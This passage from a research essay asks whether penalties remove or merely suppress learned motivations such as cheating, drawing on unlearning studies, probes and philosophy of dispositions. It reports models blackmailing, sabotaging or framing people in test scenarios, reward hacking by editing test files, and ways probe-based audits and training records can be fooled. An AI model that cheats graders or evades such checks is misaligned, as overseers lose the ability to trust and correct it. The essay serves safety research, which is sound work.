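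The two-step example supports this. Suppose the agent is a car that can't always stop in time, so even after training it hits half of the pedestrians who step in front of it. The push toward avoiding such situations is then 0.125, five times what it was when last-moment restraint worked 90% of the time, which gives the car a reason to learn to slow down near schools.

Turner accepted that the prohibition would become more sophisticated in such a world but still felt there was an important difference. The juice motivation leads the agent to situations where that motivation will influence its choices again. The prohibition doesn't lead the agent to opportunities to kill, which keep arising only because killing is easy. Turner admitted being unable to say exactly why this mattered. The difference may not matter much for the car, because traffic keeps supplying the situations it learns from.

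Prohibitions can also develop through reasoning. One commenter recalled learning as a child, through embarrassing experience, that people stop believing liars. The commenter came to treat the rule against lying as almost sacred, and later found support for it in ideas from science and game theory. This is only one person's recollection, but in this case a prohibition that began with a penalty became part of a wider view of how to live.

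### Is a penalty different from a missing reward?

Another objection is that reward and penalty may not differ in principle. If developers add the same amount to every outcome, the agent's best choice stays the same. In the two-step example, if they add 1 to each outcome involving the person, killing earns 0 and anything else earns 1. This turns the penalty for killing into a reward for not killing, but the pushes in the table don't change. Subtracting 1 from each outcome involving juice turns the reward for drinking into a penalty for going without, and the motivation to seek juice still grows.

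The commenter who raised this objection tried to reconcile it with Turner's view by suggesting that an agent would seek out a choice if at least one option were good and avoid it if every option were bad. But as the commenter acknowledged, this ignores what the agent could be doing instead. Whether a choice is worth seeking out depends on how it compares with those alternatives, and adding a constant to every outcome doesn't change that comparison.

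Turner answered that the objection holds only for optimal policies. What a real network learns depends on the path its training takes. Reward strengthens the circuits behind an action, such as approaching juice, and makes them apply more widely, while a penalty weakens them. Two networks trained with equivalent rewards could therefore generalize differently.

Turner is right that a learned policy depends on the path training took, but most current methods subtract a baseline, so adding a constant to every reward has little or no effect on that path.

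The path of training can still depend on which samples a model learns from. It did when Zhu and colleagues trained models on only their correct answers or only their mistakes. They conclude that penalizing mistakes refines what a model already knows rather than introducing entirely new behavior. This is consistent with Turner's view that a penalty itself builds little, although the experiments tested mathematics, not whether a motivation lasts.

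The asymmetry in the two-step example must therefore have another source. Once the agent has learned to drink, being near juice is worth more than being elsewhere, whereas learning restraint makes being near a person almost as good as being elsewhere. Turner's distinction is better understood as separating motivations that make further situations worth seeking from motivations that make them harmless. Developers can use rewards or penalties to teach either kind.

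### Lasting without developing

The dogs that kept jumping for 200 trials after the shocks had ended seem to contradict Turner's claim that prohibitions are less lasting. Their avoidance was persistent but not at all sophisticated, since most of them kept jumping even when they jumped into a shock. In the actor-critic account, a successful jump eventually produces no prediction error, so nothing weakens or refines the preference for jumping.

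A preference is this durable only if other learning doesn't change it. The simple actor-critic model stores a separate preference for each situation, but a neural network uses the same weights for many situations. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) showed in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* how this can make a network forget a danger. They trained a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action, on a game where a player earns more by standing higher on a hill but falls off if it goes too far. The network soon learned to avoid the edge, but with more training it came to move uphill from every position and fell off again.

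Because the network had learned to avoid falling, its recent experience contained few falls, and nothing kept its estimates for the edge accurate. A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because the penalty no longer affects training once the falls are gone from the stored experience. Lipton and colleagues added a second network that predicted danger and never discarded its examples of the moments before a fall. All the agents trained with it stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying falls more often to the original network did not help.

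*Trial without Error* (2017) found similar forgetting in a different kind of agent. After the agent mastered the video game Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action it had learned to avoid varied between one in a billion and 30%.

These experiments support Turner's conclusion for a reason the essay doesn't give. An agent that seeks juice keeps practicing how to find it, but an agent that successfully avoids a danger stops learning about it. Networks also forget trained abilities that they stop using, so practice matters rather than whether the reward was positive or negative. The agents were also small by current standards, and they started without the general knowledge of danger that a language model gets from pretraining.

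### Evidence from language models

Nobody appears to have tested Turner's thesis directly. Researchers could train one copy of a model with penalties for harming simulated people and another with rewards for protecting them, until both did equally little harm. They could then train both copies further, rewarding them for a goal that is easier to reach by harming people, including indirectly, such as by cutting off a town's water. If Turner is right, the copy trained with penalties should find harmful plans sooner.

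Existing comparisons give mixed results. Correcting bad examples reduced misalignment more than deleting them did, which supports teaching a model what to do. But when He and colleagues retrained their models on insecure code, the effects of reinforcement learning with both positive and negative advantages lasted longer than those of imitating good answers. Neither comparison tests a wish to help separately from a prohibition.

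*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) argues for emphasizing prohibitions over preferences in training, but reports no new experiments. Cheng's reasoning is that people's preferences depend on context in countless ways, so a model trained on them may learn something simpler, such as agreeing with the user. Prohibitions are finite and easier to check, and each one permanently rules out some possible answers. Cheng accepts that goals such as helpfulness and creativity still need positive preferences.

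Cheng's argument is mainly about which goals are easier to specify, whereas Turner's is about which motivations last, so both could be right. But the claim that each prohibition permanently rules something out fits a list of rules better than a trained network, because a penalty can make a different bad answer more likely, and later training can bring back the original one.

Some evidence suggests that good examples alone are not enough. Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* that training on correct answers to multiple-choice questions did little to make plausible wrong answers less likely. Training on wrong answers helped models identify them more accurately. A model trained to protect people using only good examples might therefore still accept harmful plans that look protective, although this experiment didn't involve values.

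Cheng cites Anthropic's Constitutional AI as a successful use of mostly negative rules. In this method, a model critiques its own answers against written principles. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution with a different emphasis. According to Fortune (2026), the company said models need to understand the reasons for their behavior and apply broad principles instead of mechanically following specific rules.

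In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide the closest test of this approach. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced the rate to about 3%.

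The model did not need to face such temptations during training. Training it on another dataset, in which it gave thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas of their own, reduced misconduct to about 1%. A dataset of temptations 28 times larger reduced misconduct by as much, but the model trained on advice behaved better in a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the misconduct rate was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution better.

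In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In further tests, the benefits of training on the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. That reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, though, so the tests don't show whether the benefits would survive rewards for misconduct.

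Examples that only show an AI declining had a small effect, as one would expect if bare prohibitions stay narrow. But these experiments compared different good examples for the model to imitate, not rewards with penalties. Even the most effective examples of resisting temptation drew on prohibitions, because Kutasov and colleagues produced them by telling the model that it was "deeply opposed to deception" and should defer to human decisions. These examples differed from the others in the reasoning they contained, which can support a prohibition as well as a wish to help.

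## Can removal and suppression be told apart in a neural network?

A behavior has been removed from a network if the pattern of weights that produced it is gone. Networks have millions or billions of weights, and researchers can't tell just by looking at them whether the pattern is still there, so they need a definition of removal they can test. There are four main candidates: the behavior appears on no input, the model relearns it no faster than a model that never had it, no internal feature remains that would produce it, or the model matches one trained without the behavior's cause. Each definition gives the wrong answer in some cases.

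Most of the evidence comes from research on unlearning, which usually concerns facts and memorized text, so it applies to learned motivations only by analogy.

### The behavior appears on no input

No model could meet this definition literally, because a softmax policy gives every possible answer some probability. A threshold such as one in a million solves that problem. But GPT-OSS-20B followed some misleading hints even before the training that taught it to cheat, so a model that had lost everything it learned from that training would still fail the test.

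The definition can also be too lenient. Suppose developers add a final component to a cheating model that blocks cheating on every input. The cheating is gone by this definition, but deleting the component would immediately bring it back. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested something similar by building models in which some knowledge was present, absent or deliberately suppressed. The suppressed models passed every behavioral test, but probes of their internal activity could still detect the knowledge.

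A behavioral test may not even measure behavior well. A model that picks the wrong answer on a multiple-choice test may have lost the knowledge, changed how it ranks the options or stopped writing coherently. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that models with the same multiple-choice score could differ significantly when answering in their own words.

### Relearning is no faster than first learning

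This is the savings test from animal research, and it has the same weakness in networks. A penalty can add resistance that hides the savings. Suppose a model that never learned to cheat starts with a logit of −2 for cheating and gains 0.1 per update, so it reaches 0 after 20 updates. A suppressed model starts at −6, but its surviving features let it gain 0.3 per update, so it also needs 20 updates even though it learns three times as fast.

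Developers can also train a model to relearn slowly. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) measures forgetting by how long relearning takes, and combines gradient ascent with added noise to lengthen the delay. A longer delay could mean that the old learning is gone or that the new weights are a bad starting point for any learning of that kind.

A better test is to retrain the model on part of what it lost and check whether the rest returns. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), several unlearning methods reduced a Llama model's accuracy on a set of facts to 0%. After retraining on a tenth of those facts, its accuracy on the others rose above 60% in the worst case. Resistance can't easily explain that recovery, but the retraining itself might. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that tests can add new information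 to a model and recommends adding as little as possible.

To check whether retraining revives suppressed knowledge or teaches it anew, researchers can retrain a model that was never taught the material on the same examples. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the ideal result, in which harmless training brings the forgotten material back in the unlearned model but not in the never-taught one. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studied networks that store facts as links between people, places and things. Further training without any of the forgotten facts led even a never-taught network to produce some of them, presumably because they could be inferred from related facts. An unlearned network's recovery is therefore evidence of suppression only where it exceeds the never-taught network's.

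### No internal feature would produce the behavior

This definition is too strict if it covers any possible intervention. Adding a strong enough signal to a network's activity can make it do many things it never learned, so almost every model would count as having suppressed almost every behavior.

A narrower question is whether the features that training created are still there. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measured how accessible forgotten knowledge was inside 398 unlearned models. In 85% of them, the knowledge was more accessible than in a model trained without it. On a scale from 0 for that model to 1 for the original, the median was 0.69. Among models unlearned by the same method, those in which the knowledge was more accessible also recovered more of it later. However, adding this measure to behavioral scores and tests of whether a text was in the training data barely improved predictions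 of recovery.

Finding no trace of what a network learned is weaker evidence than finding one, because researchers may have searched for the wrong thing. *Compared to What?* reports that two unlearning methods, negative preference optimization and RMU (which disrupts a model's internal activity on the forbidden subject), removed everything a linear probe could read but left the models able to relearn quickly. For the models treated with negative preference optimization, the probes suggested removal, but the speed of relearning suggested suppression. The relearning test used only one model that had never been taught the subject as a comparison, so it is unclear how much the results would vary.

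### The model matches one that was never taught

The retraining standard defines removal by comparison with a different history. Let D be all the training data and F the part that caused the behavior. A is the training procedure, and U is the procedure that is supposed to undo the effect of F. Training involves chance, so A produces a range of possible models rather than one. Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible weights,

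P[U(A(D), F) is in S] = P[A(D without F) is in S]

Approximate versions allow a small difference between the two probabilities.

Retraining a large model is usually far too expensive, but *Position* (2026) argues that this is no reason to change the definition. Researchers who can't meet the standard should say which substitute they used.

A more serious problem is that a model can fail the standard by cheating less than it did originally. After GPT-OSS-20B was trained to cheat, GRPO made it follow fewer hints than it had before that training, and few developers would want the original rate back. Undoing the training is therefore a different goal from eliminating cheating. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) argues that researchers have used one word for two such problems.

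The standard also doesn't cover behavior with several causes. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that retraining directly targets only information observable in the deleted data. A model retrained without rewards for cheating might still learn to cheat from stories about cheats.

In reinforcement learning, F is hard even to define, because the model generates its own training data and an early reward for cheating changes the answers it samples later. Deleting the rewarded cheats would leave later answers that the model would never have written if those cheats had not been rewarded. A more sensible comparison would be with a model retrained from the start after the flaw in the grader was fixed.

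Finally, *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that the result of unlearning can depend on the order of past training. Models that had learned the same material in different orders diverged within a few steps of unlearning with the same method. A method that uses only the current weights and the data to forget has no information about that order, so it can't guarantee that every model will match one retrained without that data.

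### Why weights cannot prove what a model learned from

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that a developer cannot use the finished weights to prove that the retraining standard was met, because different data can lead to the same weights.

Training usually averages the gradients of a small batch of examples and uses that average to update the weights. If two examples have gradients of 3 and 1 for some weight, the average is 2. Two other examples with gradients of 2 and 2 would move the weight by the same amount. A developer could therefore do what Thudi and colleagues call forging, which is to leave the model unchanged and rewrite the training record, replacing each batch that contained the deleted example with one that lacks it but has the same average gradient.

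Large batches make forging easier because their averages vary less. If the update from a single example has variance σ², the chance that a batch of b examples gives an average update more than ε away from the overall mean is at most

σ² / (b × ε²)

With σ² at 1 and ε at 0.1, the limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 1% for batches of 10,000. Two batches within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other, so one can replace the other. Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They sampled batches without the deleted image and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the resulting weights differed from the recorded ones by about one part in a million.

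They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, which an outsider must be able to audit. *zkUnlearner* (2025) develops one way to audit it, using cryptographic proofs that show a developer carried out the stated procedure but don't reveal the data.

Forging may be easier to catch than this suggests. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) proved in *The Measure of Deception* that data points able to imitate a given update are extremely rare. Under their assumptions, the volume of such points shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where ε is the allowed mismatch, d is the number of dimensions in the data and r depends on the model. If d − r is 10, requiring a match ten times as close lowers this limit by a factor of 100,000. A forger would have to use unusual data, which an auditor could look for. But the auditor would need the training data as well as the weights,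 so this doesn't show that a network's history can be proved from its weights alone.

A model's training history matters more for privacy than for motivation. If two histories end in exactly the same weights, the two models will respond identically to every prompt and to any further training. Someone worried about cheating therefore has no reason to care which history was real, though someone who asked a company to delete their data still does.

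Forging means that a motivation can't be defined as gone whenever the weights could have come from training without the cheating lessons. Other data with the same gradients would have taught the same cheating. The definition has to compare the model with what training without the cause of the motivation would normally produce.

### One secret and several verdicts

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, ran several of these tests on a small four-layer transformer. They trained it until it completed a sentence with a secret, such as a five-digit number, and then edited its weights so that it no longer did.

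| Test of the edited model | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the secret | Probability of about 0.0001 or less | 1.0 before the edit |
| Train for 50 steps on related text without the secret | Probability stayed below 0.0026 | Below 0.016 in a network with random weights |
| Train on the secret itself | Probability above 0.9 after 1 step | 2 steps for the unedited model |
| Probe the internal activity | 100% accuracy | 100% before the edit |

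The first two results look like removal and the last two like suppression. Reactivation therefore depends on what the further training contains. This edit would satisfy a developer who worried only about ordinary fine-tuning, but not one who expected users to teach the secret again.

However, the evidence for suppression is weaker than it looks. The direct retraining test did not compare the results with those of a model that had never been taught the secret. A model that already knew the secret still took two steps, which suggests that differences of a step or two mean little. A probe with only one secret to detect can also succeed by recognizing the words themselves.

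A second version of the experiment used nine secrets and tested each probe on a secret left out of its training. Rupa and Andy trained a clean "teacher" network on the same openings with random endings, so that it never memorized the secrets. They then trained the original network to imitate the teacher. Its probability of giving a secret fell from 0.98 to 0.00003, and its other predictions stayed about as good as before. Yet the probes still recognized the secrets 92% of the time, compared with at most 66% in the teacher. The retrained network's outputs came very close to the teacher's, but its internal activity did not, so whether it meets the retraining standard depends on whether outputs or internal activity must match.

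But the signal that the probe detects may have little to do with reciting the text. Rupa and Andy tested this on Pythia-70M, a small language model that had memorized passages such as software licenses. They removed the probe's direction from the activity of one layer, which cut the probe's advantage over a control at that layer from 0.64 to 0.16. The typical probability of each memorized word or word fragment fell by no more than about 11%, and the model kept reciting the passages. If a probe still works after a penalty, something about the old learning remains, but it may not be what produced the behavior.

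Rupa and Andy also found that training against a probe can make probe accuracy misleading. They penalized Pythia-70M for differences along the direction the probe was reading, and a new probe then classified every test passage wrongly. Reversing the new probe's answers made them all correct, so the trace was still there, but an auditor who looked only for low accuracy would have concluded that it was gone.

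### A surviving representation is not a surviving motive

A model has to represent cheating to recognize it, refuse to do it or report it in someone else's work. A model that is excellent at detecting cheating might represent it more clearly than a model that cheats. Searching for the concept of cheating would therefore be a poor way to find the motivation to cheat, and deleting the concept could leave the model unable to notice when it was cheating.

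The ability to cheat is also different from a motive to cheat. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, give the example of a person who can smoke but is not disposed to. Ability and motive are especially easy to confuse in relearning tests, because a model that can still exploit a grader has only to acquire the motive.

Researchers get better evidence by changing a feature's activity and watching what the model does. Suppose a feature is active when a task contains a loophole. If researchers raise its activity slightly, a model never taught to cheat might warn the user about the loophole, whereas a model once rewarded for cheating might exploit it. Both models represent the loophole, but the representation pushes only the second toward cheating. The change should keep the feature within its normal range, unlike the drastic change that made GPT-2 toxic again.

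This kind of experiment can identify a cause of the behavior without showing what goal, if any, the behavior serves. The model might have a fixed habit of editing test files, or it might be seeking a high score by any available means. Rescorla distinguished between similar possibilities in rats by making one of their rewards less desirable.

Researchers could test this by giving a penalized model a new way to reach the same goal. They would first reward a model for raising its score by editing test files, then penalize the editing until it stopped. In new tasks, the model would be unable to edit those files, so a habit of editing them would be useless, but the answers would be in a log it was not supposed to read. If it read the log more often than a model that had never been rewarded for editing test files, the motivation to get a high score had probably survived. Researchers would also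 have to check that both models were equally able to find the answers by openly asking them to do so.

Researchers could then tell the model that the score no longer counted. A drop in cheating would be further evidence that the model had been pursuing the score. If the model didn't cheat on the new tasks, the result would be harder to interpret, because the motivation might be gone or the new situation might not activate it.

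### Where is the packing?

Philosophers have a similar problem with dispositions, which are properties such as fragility that an object can have without showing them. On the simplest theory, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a well-known counterexample in which a glass wrapped in packing material wouldn't break if struck, but most people would still call it fragile. The packing masks the fragility without removing it. *On Dispositional Masks* adds that the packing masks the fragility even if nobody ever drops the glass. Similarly, a motivation could stay suppressed in a model that never encounters the situation that would reveal it.

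Some philosophers, including Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, disagree. They hold that a packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. On either view, we can tell the glass from the packing because we can unwrap it. A system prompt that forbids cheating, or a filter on a model's answers, is like the packing because it can also be removed. After a penalty, however, both the motivation and whatever holds it back are weights in the same network.

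Handfield and Bird argue that a permanent mask inside an object removes the disposition. For example, Joon is lactose intolerant but can drink milk by adding the enzyme lactase to it, whereas Jim's body makes lactase. The same enzyme protects them both, but nobody would say that Jim has a masked intolerance. If Handfield and Bird are right, a network whose weights reliably prevent it from cheating is not disposed to cheat, even if the old circuit is intact.

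They allow for a possible exception when the mask is temporary. A person who gets stomach aches from lemons might prevent one by drinking milk first, and one could still say that they are disposed to get them. By this reasoning, whether a model still has a suppressed disposition could depend on what happens to its weights later. The inhibition is permanent if nobody ever retrains the model, but perhaps temporary if anyone can download and fine-tune the weights.

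One could also attribute the disposition to part of the network, but Handfield and Bird point out that this requires a principled reason for choosing one part over another. They call this the privileging problem. They describe a uranium pile with a fail-safe that drops boron rods into it before it can melt down. The uranium alone is still disposed to melt down, but the uranium, rods and fail-safe together are not.

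Removal and suppression are especially hard to tell apart in a network's weights, because any trained network can be described as its old weights plus a change. If a penalty lowers a weight from 2 to 0, one could say that the weight is gone or that it is still 2 with an inhibition of −2 added. Both descriptions give the same network. To call part of the network suppression, one needs a way to remove that part and leave the rest working, such as a change of prompt, a little training or a targeted edit.

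Sometimes the changes made by training can be separated from the original model. Developers often leave the original weights alone and store the changes in a separate file, called an adapter. Deleting that file restores the old model. But developers can also add the adapter's numbers to the original weights and save only the totals. The model then behaves exactly as it did with the separate adapter, but someone who has only the merged weights may not know what to subtract. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) makes a related point about facts, that how one can remove a record depends on where the system stores it.

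Ordinary unlearning may also leave learned answers in the weights and counteract them. *Erase or Hide?* estimated how parts of a network pushed it toward or away from the answers it had been trained to forget. In most models, unlearning had mainly strengthened the influences against those answers rather than weakening the influences in their favor.

### Removal as a matter of degree

Choi has argued that internal masks lead to absurd results, because if an object can have a disposition that another part of it always blocks, then healthy birds are disposed to fall out of the sky. They have weight, and only their ability to fly keeps them up. Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, replies that a disposition isn't fully specified until one states the circumstances. The bird is disposed to fall in a vacuum but not in ordinary air. Dispositions also differ in strength. A football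 player who scores on only 30% of runs and drops the ball on 20% might still count as having both dispositions.

Applied to networks, this suggests that "removed" and "suppressed" are incomplete descriptions until one states a set of inputs and an amount of further training. One could then measure

excess = rate in the treated model − rate in a never-taught model

with both models tested on the same inputs after the same training. In the insecure-code experiment, the excess after GRPO was 1.7 percentage points before retraining and −20.2 points after 18,000 examples. Instead of a verdict, this says that slightly more misalignment remained at first and that the model then resisted relearning it. The amount of training has to be limited, because with enough of it both models will learn almost anything.

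The choice of measure also matters, and two papers with seemingly different results for RMU can both be correct because they measure different things. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates how much knowledge remains in a model, and by that estimate RMU was one of the most effective methods. *Compared to What?* found that models treated with RMU could still relearn quickly.

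The best objection to this view is that it describes a model's behavior but not the cause. A glass breaks when struck, dropped or squeezed because of its structure, and knowing that structure lets us predict what will happen in untested cases. Developers likewise want to predict how a model will respond to prompts and training they didn't think of. Two models could have the same excess on every listed test even though only one contains an intact motivation that an unlisted prompt would activate.

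A defender can reply that those two models do differ in degree on the unlisted prompt. If two models responded identically to every possible input and every possible course of training, it is hard to see what it would mean for one of them to have a hidden motivation. But nobody can run all those tests, so the objection still holds in practice. Researchers have to combine a finite list of results with an account of what is going on inside the network, and that account is credible only if it predicts results that were not on the list. For example, if a penalty in one context left the shared source of cheating intact, the model should cheat more than one that was never taught to cheat when it is put in a new context without the cue that the inhibition depends on, but it should not if the penalty weakened that source.
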